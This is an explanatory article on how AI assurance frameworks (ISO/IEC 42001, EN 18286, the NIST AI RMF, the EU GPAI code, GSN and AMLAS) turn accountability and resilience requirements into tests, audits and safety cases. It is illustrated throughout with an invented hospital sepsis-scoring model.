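# Accountability and resilience requirements for deployed machine learning: how assurance frameworks turn them into tests and audits

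## What accountability, resilience and assurance mean for a model in use

Assurance of artificial intelligence (AI) means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system, and the people behind it, meet stated requirements. Standards bodies, regulators and companies have written frameworks to guide this work, and these frameworks repeatedly call for accountability and resilience. Accountability means that a named party must explain and justify what a system does, and faces consequences for it. Resilience is a system's ability to keep working acceptably through disturbances and recover from them. These disturbances include broken data feeds, attacks and slow changes in the population the system serves.

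Few people object to requiring accountability and resilience of a deployed model, but both are hard to check. Accountability can't be measured directly, and a system that has run smoothly for a year may not have faced difficult conditions. An assurance framework is useful to the extent that it turns these requirements into tests and audits whose results an outsider can examine. Anyone writing one must first define the two terms, which the main documents define differently.

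### From a trained model to a system in use

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program extracts patterns from example data, instead of a programmer writing out the rules. The result is a trained model, which is essentially a large formula that turns one set of numbers into another. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define models and AI systems separately in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The standard defines a model as a representation of something, often a mathematical one, and an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

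In an invented example, a hospital buys a model that scores 1,000 ward patients a week for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The company that developed the model and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The model is a file on the provider's computers, but its effect on the ward depends on an electronic record that passes on pulse, temperature and blood results, software that converts units and fills gaps, an alert threshold that somebody chose, and a nurse or doctor who decides whether to act. The outcome affects the patients, most of whom never learn that they were scored.

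The data change too. ISO/IEC distinguish test data from production data. Developers use test data, which must not overlap with the training data, to assess a finished model. Production data arrive once the system is in operation. A good test result indicates how the model will perform on the ward only while the production data resemble the test data. If the hospital's laboratory replaces its analysers, the production data shift even though the model has not changed. Engineers call this drift, and they use the same word for a change in how the data relate to the outcome. Some systems also keep learning during operation, so the model itself changes.

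A system with more parts involves more people. The roles in ISO/IEC 22989 include provider, producer, customer, partner and subject, along with the relevant authorities. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) lists leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Suppose the system misses a case of sepsis because a blood result never arrived. The provider wrote the software that replaced the missing result with an average value, the hospital's technicians ran the data feed, and a clinical committee set the threshold. Each can blame the others, and examining the model file would reveal nothing wrong.

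### Where the definitions part

The wording of ISO/IEC 22989 on trustworthiness appears in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page where the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42, compares definitions across its standards. The main American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers these terms in its section *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). NIST took much of its wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general vocabulary for information technology.

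| Term | 22989, from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | TS 5723, from ISO/IEC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The state of being accountable, to another party, for an allocated responsibility | The same core; for systems, unique traceability of actions; for governance, a duty to account, accept responsibility and disclose results | No one-line definition; it presupposes transparency and depends on each actor's role |
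| Reliability | "Consistent intended behaviour and results" | That wording for cybersecurity; for systems, performance without failure for a given time under given conditions | The wording for systems |
| Robustness | A steady level of performance under "any circumstances" | The same, under "a variety of circumstances" | The TS 5723 wording |
| Resilience | Quick recovery of operational condition after an incident | For governance, anticipating and adapting to, resisting or quickly recovering from disruption; for systems, maintaining functions and degrading gracefully | Withstanding adverse events, or maintaining functions and degrading gracefully; also returning to normal function |

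Accountability can mean that a person or organisation must answer for decisions, or that a record ties each action to whoever took it, which is traceability. A log can prove which nurse dismissed an alert, but not who answers for a threshold that set off forty alerts in a shift. A guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists accountability under security, next to authenticity, where the traceability meaning fits best. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader definition from an earlier survey, in which a third party can assess the system and somebody bears responsibility when it fails. None of these definitions spells out consequences, and without them a party can answer badly and carry on as before.

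The definitions of robustness differ on whether a system must perform equally well under any circumstances or under "a variety of circumstances". No system can meet the first standard, and no tester could try every circumstance. The second can be tested if somebody lists the circumstances to try. NIST also asks that a robust system limit potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Reliability is a narrower idea, which in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) concerns success or failure under expected conditions, while resilience concerns unexpected ones.

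The definitions differ most on resilience. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as quick recovery after an incident and leaves out how well the system functions until then. The system definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723 is nearly the reverse. It covers maintaining functions and degrading gracefully, but not returning to normal. Both documents were published in July 2022. NIST adopts the TS 5723 idea in one paragraph and, in the next, describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function.

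The choice of definition affects which system is judged more resilient. Suppose the hospital's laboratory feed fails. One system stops scoring and is back to normal within an hour. Another carries on for three days using only pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and catches fewer cases. The first system does better under the 22989 definition, and the second does better under the TS 5723 definition. At 1,000 patients a week, the hospital scores about six an hour, so the stoppage leaves six patients without a score, while about 430 are scored without blood results over the three days. If 5% of patients have sepsis, and the alert catches 80% of cases normally and 70% without blood results, the one-hour stoppage would lead to about a quarter of one additional missed case on average, and the three days without blood results would lead to about two. A full-day stoppage would lead to nearly six.

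Harm therefore depends on both how far performance falls and how long it stays down, and the worse system can pass under a definition that covers only one. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) covers both with a scheme based on two performance levels, an intended one and a lower minimum. The system is in normal operation while performance is above the intended level, degraded between the two levels, and interrupted below the minimum. A robust or adaptive system stays in normal operation under slight to moderate disturbance. A survivable system returns to normal from the degraded range, and a recoverable one returns from interruption. The scheme counts all four abilities as parts of resilience.

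Other writers separate robustness from resilience, which that scheme joins. In *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018), robustness determines how much damage an unexpected disturbance does, and resilience determines how quickly the system recovers from it. Systems engineers also differ on whether resilience includes preparation. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference guide for the profession, contrasts a reactive view, limited to what happens after adversity strikes, with a proactive view that includes action beforehand. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, which the Spanish AI supervision agency AESIA (2025) quotes in its guide to robustness, explains technical robustness as a requirement that systems be "resilient" to errors, faults and unexpected situations. One of the recital's examples of a technical solution is a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its own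 operation, so on this reading a system that stops can be showing robustness.

The vocabulary may still converge, as NIST is revising its framework and ISO is preparing two amendments to 22989. A method for measuring resilience is further off, because the ballot on whether to start work on ISO/IEC's *Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025) opened only in November 2025. For now, it is safest to treat resistance and recovery as two parts of resilience and measure them separately.

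### Assurance, audit, certification and conformity assessment

The terms for the checking work are not settled either. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University borrow a distinction from business accounting, in which an audit verifies a company's statements and records, and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. For AI, they describe an audit as a check of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, that aims to find what is wrong. Assurance, in their account, also covers processes, runs throughout the system's life, and aims to improve the system.

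Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use the words differently. Raji and colleagues describe audits that run through the whole development process, Birhane and colleagues describe "ecosystem audits" that cover how an organisation designs and deploys its systems, and Mökander divides audits into process audits and technology audits. These researchers would count much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance as auditing. The contrast in tone is the weakest of the three, because a hospital can commission an audit simply to learn what to fix. An audit's form distinguishes it more reliably. Scaramuzza and colleagues stress that auditing requires a baseline fixed in advance, which can be technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. An audit is therefore an examination against stated criteria that ends in findings or an opinion, and it is one element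 of assurance, as Kim and colleagues also hold.

Certification and conformity assessment come from product standards. In certification, an outside body examines something against a standard and issues a certificate. Conformity assessment is the wider procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets the requirements of a law or standard. It may involve a certificate, or only the provider's own checks and declaration where the rules allow that. A certificate can cover an organisation, a management system or a product, and the hospital should check which. SC 42's matrix has a single row for all three, and the row is empty. A certificate for the provider's management system, meaning its documented policies, roles, procedures and reviews, is evidence about how the company runs, but the certifier may never have tested the sepsis model.

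### From principle to judgement

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and their TS 5723 adds that verifiability includes measurement and demonstration through objective evidence. Demonstrating that a system meets an expectation takes several steps. A principle states a broad aim. A requirement specifies what a particular party must do, or a particular system must achieve, to serve that aim. A criterion restates the requirement so that an examiner can find it true or false. Evidence is the record or measurement relevant to the criterion, and judgement is the decision about whether the evidence is good enough.

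AESIA works through such a chain for a system that detects false reports. The risk analysis found that a stray keyword might cause the system to classify a true report as false, so that nobody dealt with it properly. The system was therefore required to respond uniformly to small changes in wording. To check this, the guide has testers take equal numbers of true and false reports, change 5% of the words at random, and measure how much the output varies. The guide calls the result local because it applies only to inputs close to the reports the testers chose.

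For the hospital, the accountability principle is that somebody answers for the sepsis scores. The requirement is that the hospital names a clinician who answers for the alert threshold, the provider names a manager who answers for changes to the model, and both keep records. A possible criterion is that, for any score from the past year, the hospital can produce, within one working day, a record of the model version, the input data, which member of staff saw the score and who was then responsible for the threshold. An examiner draws 50 scores at random and finds complete records for 47.

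The system fails the criterion as written, because the criterion covers any score. The examiner still has to judge how serious the failure is. Three gaps in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17% for the true rate of missing records, or roughly 10 to 170 of each week's 1,000 patients. Three gaps on the same night shift would point to a different fault from three scattered ones. The records establish only traceability. To learn whether anyone is answerable, the examiner has to ask the named clinician to justify the threshold and find out what the hospital did the last time an answer was poor.

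The resilience principle is that patients stay safe when a data feed fails. The requirement is that the system detects the loss of laboratory results, warns staff and returns to normal scoring. Its criterion needs separate limits for resistance and recovery. For resistance, a warning must appear on every ward screen within five minutes of the loss, with no unmarked scores in the meantime. For recovery, normal scoring must resume within 60 minutes of the feed's return. To gather evidence, engineers deliberately disconnect the feed ten times in a test copy of the system, a technique known as fault injection. The warnings and markings work every time, and normal scoring resumes within the limit in nine runs but takes 95 minutes in the tenth.

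The extra 35 minutes would delay three or four scores. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether 60 minutes was a sensible limit and whether nurses check patients by hand during the gap, which cannot be learned from a test copy. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. That choice matters because a system can pass every criterion and still be wrong for the ward. 22989 distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

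Even with better evidence, an auditor still has to decide on compliance. Scaramuzza and colleagues propose that providers use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show that an approved model produced a given output from approved data without disclosing the model or the data. They present the proof as evidence for the auditor to consider in making that decision.

### Five views of good evidence

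People who accept every step of this chain still disagree about which evidence deserves the most trust, and there are five competing views. Some put certified management procedures first, under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, arguing that an organisation with clear duties and regular reviews can catch faults that nobody foresaw. Others want an assurance case, in which the provider argues from evidence, claim by claim, that the system has a stated property in a stated setting, such as safety on these particular wards. A third group trusts measured tests, like the ten disconnections, because the results can disprove a supplier's confident claims. A fourth group prefers monitoring in operation, arguing that conditions will arise on the ward that no tester thought of, and that these can be seen only in live records. The fifth group is mainly concerned with who examines the evidence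 and favours independent audit, arguing that a provider that wants the sale and a hospital that has already paid are both poor judges of their own records.

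## Assurance through management systems and assigned duties

One argument for certified procedures is that roles, records and reviews have to exist before a failure, and a management system is how an organisation makes sure they do. Suppose a ward patient dies of sepsis because the system replaced a missing blood result with an average value and never raised an alert. The family, the hospital's board and the regulator will want to know who chose the alert threshold, who knew about the averages and who could have switched the system off. If nobody was responsible for these things at the time, an investigation can assign blame but can't answer those questions, because no one made the decisions. Any reasons that staff write down afterwards are recollections influenced by the outcome.

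A single procedure can also cover many systems. A company with 40 models needs 40 sets of test results but can use one procedure for approving changes, and any flaw an auditor finds in that procedure applies to all 40. Procedures help even with faults that nobody foresaw, because a duty officer with authority to suspend scoring can do so whatever the cause. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, worked on the European standard in this field from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes such a standard as turning legal requirements into practical processes that somebody can verify.

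### ISO/IEC 42001 and its selectable controls

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the international standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the sepsis provider and the hospital could seek a certificate. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the organisation to work out its circumstances and decide what the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to set a policy and assign roles, and clause 6 requires planning for risks, objectives and the effects of AI systems on people. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents, and clause 8 carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and deal with their causes.

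An organisation that claims conformity must meet all seven clauses. Annex A lists more concrete measures, with 38 controls under nine headings. They include defining AI roles, recording event logs and dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers. The organisation compares this list with its own risk assessment, picks the controls it needs and adds any that the list lacks. It then justifies each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability.

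Letting organizations choose which controls to apply is sensible because the same standard has to fit both a hospital and a software company. A hospital that trains no models can reasonably leave out controls on acquiring training data. But it might also leave out event logs because the provider keeps them, and the provider's logs might record every score but not which nurse saw it. The certificate alone would not show this gap, so a buyer or regulator should obtain the statement of applicability and read the exclusions before relying on the certificate.

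### How a certification audit works

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage 1 of an initial audit, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch work and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. Certification runs in three-year cycles, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year.

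Audit teams check only a sample of records. ISO 19011, the international guide to auditing management systems, allows auditors to choose their samples by judgement or by statistical method. Judgement lets an experienced auditor pick records that seem likely to have faults, such as those for a software release made the night before a holiday, but it gives no estimate of how many other records are faulty. A random sample allows such an estimate but can still miss a fault. Suppose the provider has 12 systems, only the sepsis system lacks a proper test file, and the auditors draw four systems at random. The chance that they miss the sepsis system is 8/12, or 67%. If the next two annual audits each make a fresh random draw of four, the chance of missing it all three times is still about 30%. Auditors who check a different four each year are certain to examine it by the third year.

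Sampling is more likely to find a lapse when the records all come from one system. If 10% of change records lack an approval, a random sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one of these records, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

An auditor who finds an unmet requirement records a nonconformity, stating the requirement and the evidence that the organisation failed to meet it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor ones on the same requirement can amount to a major one. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify the correction of every major nonconformity and accept a plan for correcting every minor one. In the earlier example, an examiner found complete records for 47 of 50 sepsis scores. The three gaps would probably count as minor if they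 were scattered, but could well be major if they all came from one night shift when nobody was responsible for the threshold, because that would point to a failure to allocate duties properly.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. They chiefly concern the competence of the people who carry out audits and decide on certificates, and how the body works out the length of an audit. An auditor who knows management systems but not machine learning could accept a test report in which the test data overlap with the training data. Without rules on audit length, a certifier could win clients by offering implausibly short audits. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bar a certifier from acting as a management system consultant to the organisations it certifies, although clients still choose and pay their certifier.

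The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, a consequence that definitions of accountability usually leave out. That penalty falls on the organisation, not on the manager who ignored a warning. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified clients to put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has been certified.

### EN 18286 and its two layers

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems under product-safety rules. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system with 13 listed elements. The last is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for the other 12.

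CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote EN 18286:2026 to give providers a way to meet Article 17. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Much of its content appears in *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that their joint AI committee, CEN/CLC JTC 21, released for comment in October 2025. The committee changed some clause numbers and revised the legal annex before publication, so the draft is only a guide to the final standard.

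*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) divides the standard into two layers. The organisation layer (clauses 4 to 7 and 10) covers the quality management system, management responsibility, planning, support and performance evaluation, and closely resembles ISO/IEC 42001. The product life cycle layer (clauses 8 and 9) covers each system from conception through design, testing and release to monitoring and incidents. Its nearest model is ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. The three presenters work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification and testing, so their case for a second standard is partly a sales pitch. However, the difference between the layers is clear in the draft.

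The standard also changes what "quality" means. ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, defines it as how far a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements, including those of customers. The draft of EN 18286 from CEN/CLC JTC 21 restricts it to characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. If nurses complain of forty alerts in a shift, in an ordinary quality system this is a quality problem because the customer is unhappy. Under EN 18286 it is a quality problem only if a legal requirement is at stake, for instance because tired nurses have begun to dismiss true alerts. The EN 18286 definition also covers the patient's health and safety, even though the patient isn't a customer.

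Under this definition, "quality" refers to very little for systems outside the high-risk categories, because Article 17 doesn't apply to their providers. Naderi and colleagues reviewed a late draft of the standard clause by clause and judged that, for such a provider, about 47% of it can be assessed as written, about 37% needs reinterpretation, and about 16%, the regulatory core, has nothing to apply to. According to the published scope statement, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard is primarily intended for organisations that supply high-risk systems.

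### Evidence on each system

The provider writes one set of management documents for all its systems but must produce evidence for each system separately. The draft requires it to translate the law into explicit features of each system, described completely and unambiguously enough that someone can verify them. Test plans must include numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures for accepting the results, and the provider must keep those results. Every version of the system must be traceable to its documents and to the organisations that received it. Monitoring after release must allow the provider to evaluate whether each system still complies. When the provider finds a nonconformity, it must determine how far the problem extends, and the draft gives the example of checking whether a fault in one system affects the others.

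ISO/IEC 42001 offers much less of this. Naderi and colleagues find that it has process-level requirements for design and testing, data management controls that an organisation can select, and an evaluation of the organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires monitoring of the product. They find nothing in it that matches the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Their finding on incidents is a little harsh, since Annex A has a control on communicating incidents to users, but an organisation may exclude that control, and it sets no legal deadline. The draft of EN 18286 gives providers at most two days to report a serious incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

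The draft was looser than ISO/IEC 42001 on internal audits, which the standard requires at planned intervals. The draft mentioned internal and external audits only among the information that a management review "should" include.

A provider that already runs an ISO/IEC 42001 system can build on it, because its requirements for leadership, planning, support and document control overlap heavily with those of EN 18286. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* recommends that such a provider map its system to the AI Act's obligations, and that other providers extend their existing quality systems. A maker of medical software, such as the sepsis provider, would normally extend its ISO 13485 system.

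### What the legal annex covers

A harmonised standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal cites it. EN 18286:2026 was cited on 14 October 2026, the date Digital Policy Alert gives for Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. A provider that follows the standard can now rely on a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A certificate is only one way for a provider to show that it follows the standard. The duties will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

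Annex ZA maps the standard to the law. The mapping below is from CEN/CLC JTC 21's October 2025 draft. Only the revised annex in the published standard has legal effect.

| AI Act provision | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation before release | 8.7.1 |
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system | 4.1–4.4, 5.1, 5.3.1–5.3.3 |
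| Article 17(1)(a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 |
| Article 17(1)(b) | Design and design control | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| Article 17(1)(c) and (d) | Quality control, testing and validation | 8.4 |
| Article 17(1)(e) | Technical specifications and standards | 4.4 |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, provided the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
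| Article 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | Monitoring after release | 9.4 |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| Article 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| Article 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| Article 17(1)(l) | Resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| Article 17(1)(m) | Accountability framework | 5.3.1–5.3.3 |

The draft listed Article 17(2), on fitting the quality management system to the provider's size, as not covered. The absence of Article 15 matters more for resilience because that article contains the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC are dealing with those requirements in other standards. A provider's procedures can therefore be presumed to be in order without any presumption that its model withstands a broken data feed. The draft barely mentions resilience, though a note on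 monitoring gives "resilience failures" as a possible reason why a system misses its performance objectives.

Clause 5.3 of the draft addresses accountability by requiring top management to assign responsibility for the quality system and for reporting on its performance. The provider defines decision-making authority for every system covered. One specific role must be accountable for overseeing the risk management system and approving risk control measures. A provider may outsource the work but remains responsible for its compliance.

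### Who holds which duty

The draft standard EN 18286 places duties on the provider and almost none on the hospital that deploys the system. Where the provider can't monitor a system without the deployer's help, the draft requires the provider to put monitoring instructions in the manual, but it can't compel ward staff to follow them. Other frameworks do more to divide duties between and within organisations.

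The NIST framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and supports the other three. Its subcategory 2.1 calls for roles and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks to be documented and clear to everyone involved. Subcategory 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about those risks. Subcategory 6.2 covers resilience, calling for contingency processes in case high-risk data or AI systems from third parties fail. The framework is voluntary and NIST issues no certificates, so an organisation can adopt Govern in full without any outsider checking.

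Govern also doesn't specify which organisation should hold a given duty. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which applies subcategory 2.1 to models that other companies build on, offers a usable rule that a party should take on a task if it has, or could develop, either enough information and capability to act constructively or substantially more than the other parties have. Developers should give downstream parties the information they need, and those parties should use it and request more if it isn't enough. The rule also works well for the sepsis model, although that isn't a general-purpose model. Only the provider knows how its software fills in missing values, and only the hospital knows that its laboratory is about to replace the analysers, so each should be accountable for its own part and for informing the other.

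The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has the fullest scheme for assigning duties within a single company. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a very large scale. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, mainly explains these four. Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk, and is typically the job of a board committee. Ownership means managing the risks day to day, including responding to serious incidents, and belongs to executives and the managers under them. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and keeping watch on what they do. The code suggests assigning this to a chief risk officer or similar executive, who should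 not also run research or product development. Assurance means giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate, and usually falls to internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate.

This scheme is useful because it separates these duties. A product manager who owns a risk has an incentive to believe it is under control, so someone else must be responsible for questioning that belief. Signatories must describe the allocation in their published or internal safety frameworks, give the people assigned these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power (Measure 8.2), and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). DG CNECT concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification, which suggests that signatories can't determine their duties from the text alone.

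Outsiders can check part of this from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses criteria that include an executive risk officer, a system for tracking risks, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. These criteria cover what a framework includes, so a company could meet them even if nobody consulted its risk officer. The code carries less legal weight than EN 18286. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal create a presumption of conformity.

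### A responsibility table for the hospital

In this invented case, the hospital and provider have agreed on a one-page table that sets out the same four responsibilities for the sepsis system. An auditor compares the table with the supporting records.

| Duty | Who answers | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole arrangement | Hospital board's safety committee | Minutes of two reviews in the past year |
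| Ownership of the alert threshold | Hospital's lead sepsis clinician | Signed decision with reasons, but the review is four months overdue |
| Ownership of model changes | Provider's release manager | Complete records for every version |
| Ownership of the rule for missing blood results | Nobody | A software default, with no record of a decision |
| Authority to suspend scoring | "The duty manager" | No mention of it in the duty manager's instructions |
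| Monitoring of the laboratory feed | Hospital's head of clinical IT | Fault log complete on weekdays and empty at weekends |
| Assurance | Hospital's lead sepsis clinician | A favourable annual report on the clinician's own threshold |

The empty entry for missing blood results is the easiest to find and the most serious for the patient in the opening example. It also shows why the table has to cover both organisations. The provider's auditor might see the rule as a clinical matter for the hospital, while the hospital's auditor might see it as a software detail.

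Other gaps are harder to see because the table has an entry in the relevant box. An auditor who only read the table would accept "the duty manager", and would have to phone whoever was on duty to discover the problem. The empty weekend log might mean that the feed never fails on Sundays or that nobody is watching, so the auditor would have to compare it with the laboratory's own records. The last row has a real name and a punctual report, but the clinician is reviewing their own decision. Spotting that takes no technical knowledge, which supports the claim that outsiders can examine assigned duties with little effort.

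### The objection about paperwork

Critics object that management systems certify paperwork. An organisation could fill every role, document every review and still run a model that misses a third of sepsis cases. The objection has considerable force against ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard concerns the organisation, the organisation selects its own controls, and auditors may never examine the documentation for the system that affects a particular patient.

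Defenders of EN 18286 can reply that it ties procedures to evidence on each system. An auditor can pick the sepsis system and ask for the requirement on lost blood results, the test plan with its limit, the test results, the version tested and the version now running on the ward. If one of these is missing or two of them conflict, a well-written procedure does not make up for it. For the ten disconnections of the laboratory feed, the file should contain all ten runs, an explanation of the one that overran the recovery limit and a record of what the provider did about it. A file with nine runs and no explanation would be a nonconformity that the auditor could find without understanding the model.

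This reply refutes the claim that management systems never address the product, but it has limits. The draft requires acceptance thresholds for test results but doesn't set them, so a provider could allow six hours for recovery and pass every time. The auditor can challenge that figure only by using the risk assessment, which the provider also wrote. For work across the life cycle, the draft requires enough evidence to give confidence that the processes ran as planned. Whether well-run processes lead to good results on the ward is an empirical question.

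For AI in medical devices and similar regulated products, a notified body also examines the provider's technical documentation. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Naderi and colleagues point out that this body can demand more evidence, and that it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. For the sepsis system, the notified body could then disconnect the laboratory feed as a test, but only if it had first found reason for doubt in the documentation.

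## Assurance through a structured argument

The provider's file on the sepsis system contains the results of ten tests in which engineers disconnected the laboratory feed. The file shows that the tests were run, but not what the results prove. They could support a narrow claim, that the software detects a lost connection, or a broad one, that patients stay safe whenever blood results go wrong. The broad claim needs much more support. Safety engineers hold that evidence means little until someone states what it is meant to show, in what setting, and why it is enough. They write this down in an assurance case, or a safety case when the property in question is safety.

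A written argument gives critics something specific to challenge. It also connects evidence otherwise kept in separate files, such as a certificate for the provider's procedures, a set of test results and a fault log from the wards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses aircraft as an example. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm, not only because it didn't crash during tests.

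Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965 and extended them to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Under this style of regulation, the authorities set goals and each operator argues that its own installation meets them. This approach suits machine learning because engineers in that field have few settled rules to follow.

### The parts of an assurance case

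Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle at the top contains the main claim, for example that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A parallelogram below it contains the strategy, which explains how several smaller claims support the main one. The author keeps dividing claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly, and a circle refers to that evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give the context, such as the software version, the hospital wards where it is used and the meaning of key terms. Ovals marked "A" contain assumptions, which the author accepts without proof, and ovals marked "J" justify choices such as the strategy. A small diamond under a claim means that it still needs support.

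GSN draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the link between evidence and claim a warrant. In an example from Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a knock at the door is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you expect your friend at about that time. Similarly, the ten disconnections are good evidence about the wards only if the test copy behaves like the live system. Warrants are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

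*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of argument that a safety case can use, including comparison and adherence to recognised standards. A safety case could therefore include a certificate under EN 18286, as long as an argument links the provider's procedures to safety on these wards.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is York's method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out 17 activities in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stages and expands the last one, bringing the total to 18 activities. The method is mainly for models that learn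 from labelled examples before release, such as the sepsis model.

Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable GSN template with blanks for the details of a particular system. The team completes the pattern at the end of the stage, and the six completed arguments make up the safety case. The table leaves out the blank patterns, which are also inputs, and the completed arguments, which are also outputs.

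| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | What the argument pattern claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; results of validating them | The model requirements are a valid translation of the component's, and the model meets them |
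| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements with a justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The model meets its requirements on the internal test data, and the development approach was appropriate |
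| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | Independent tests, formal proof or both show that the model meets each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and environment; specification of the deployment platform | A log of deployment assumptions; a platform validation report; an integration test plan and results | The component meets its safety requirements in the real system, and someone manages any assumption that fails in use |

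Paterson and colleagues apply the stages to a car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1 they require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, and to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a 1% rate means a false detection about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if another component compares many frames before the car brakes, which is why the pattern includes a description of the whole system as context.

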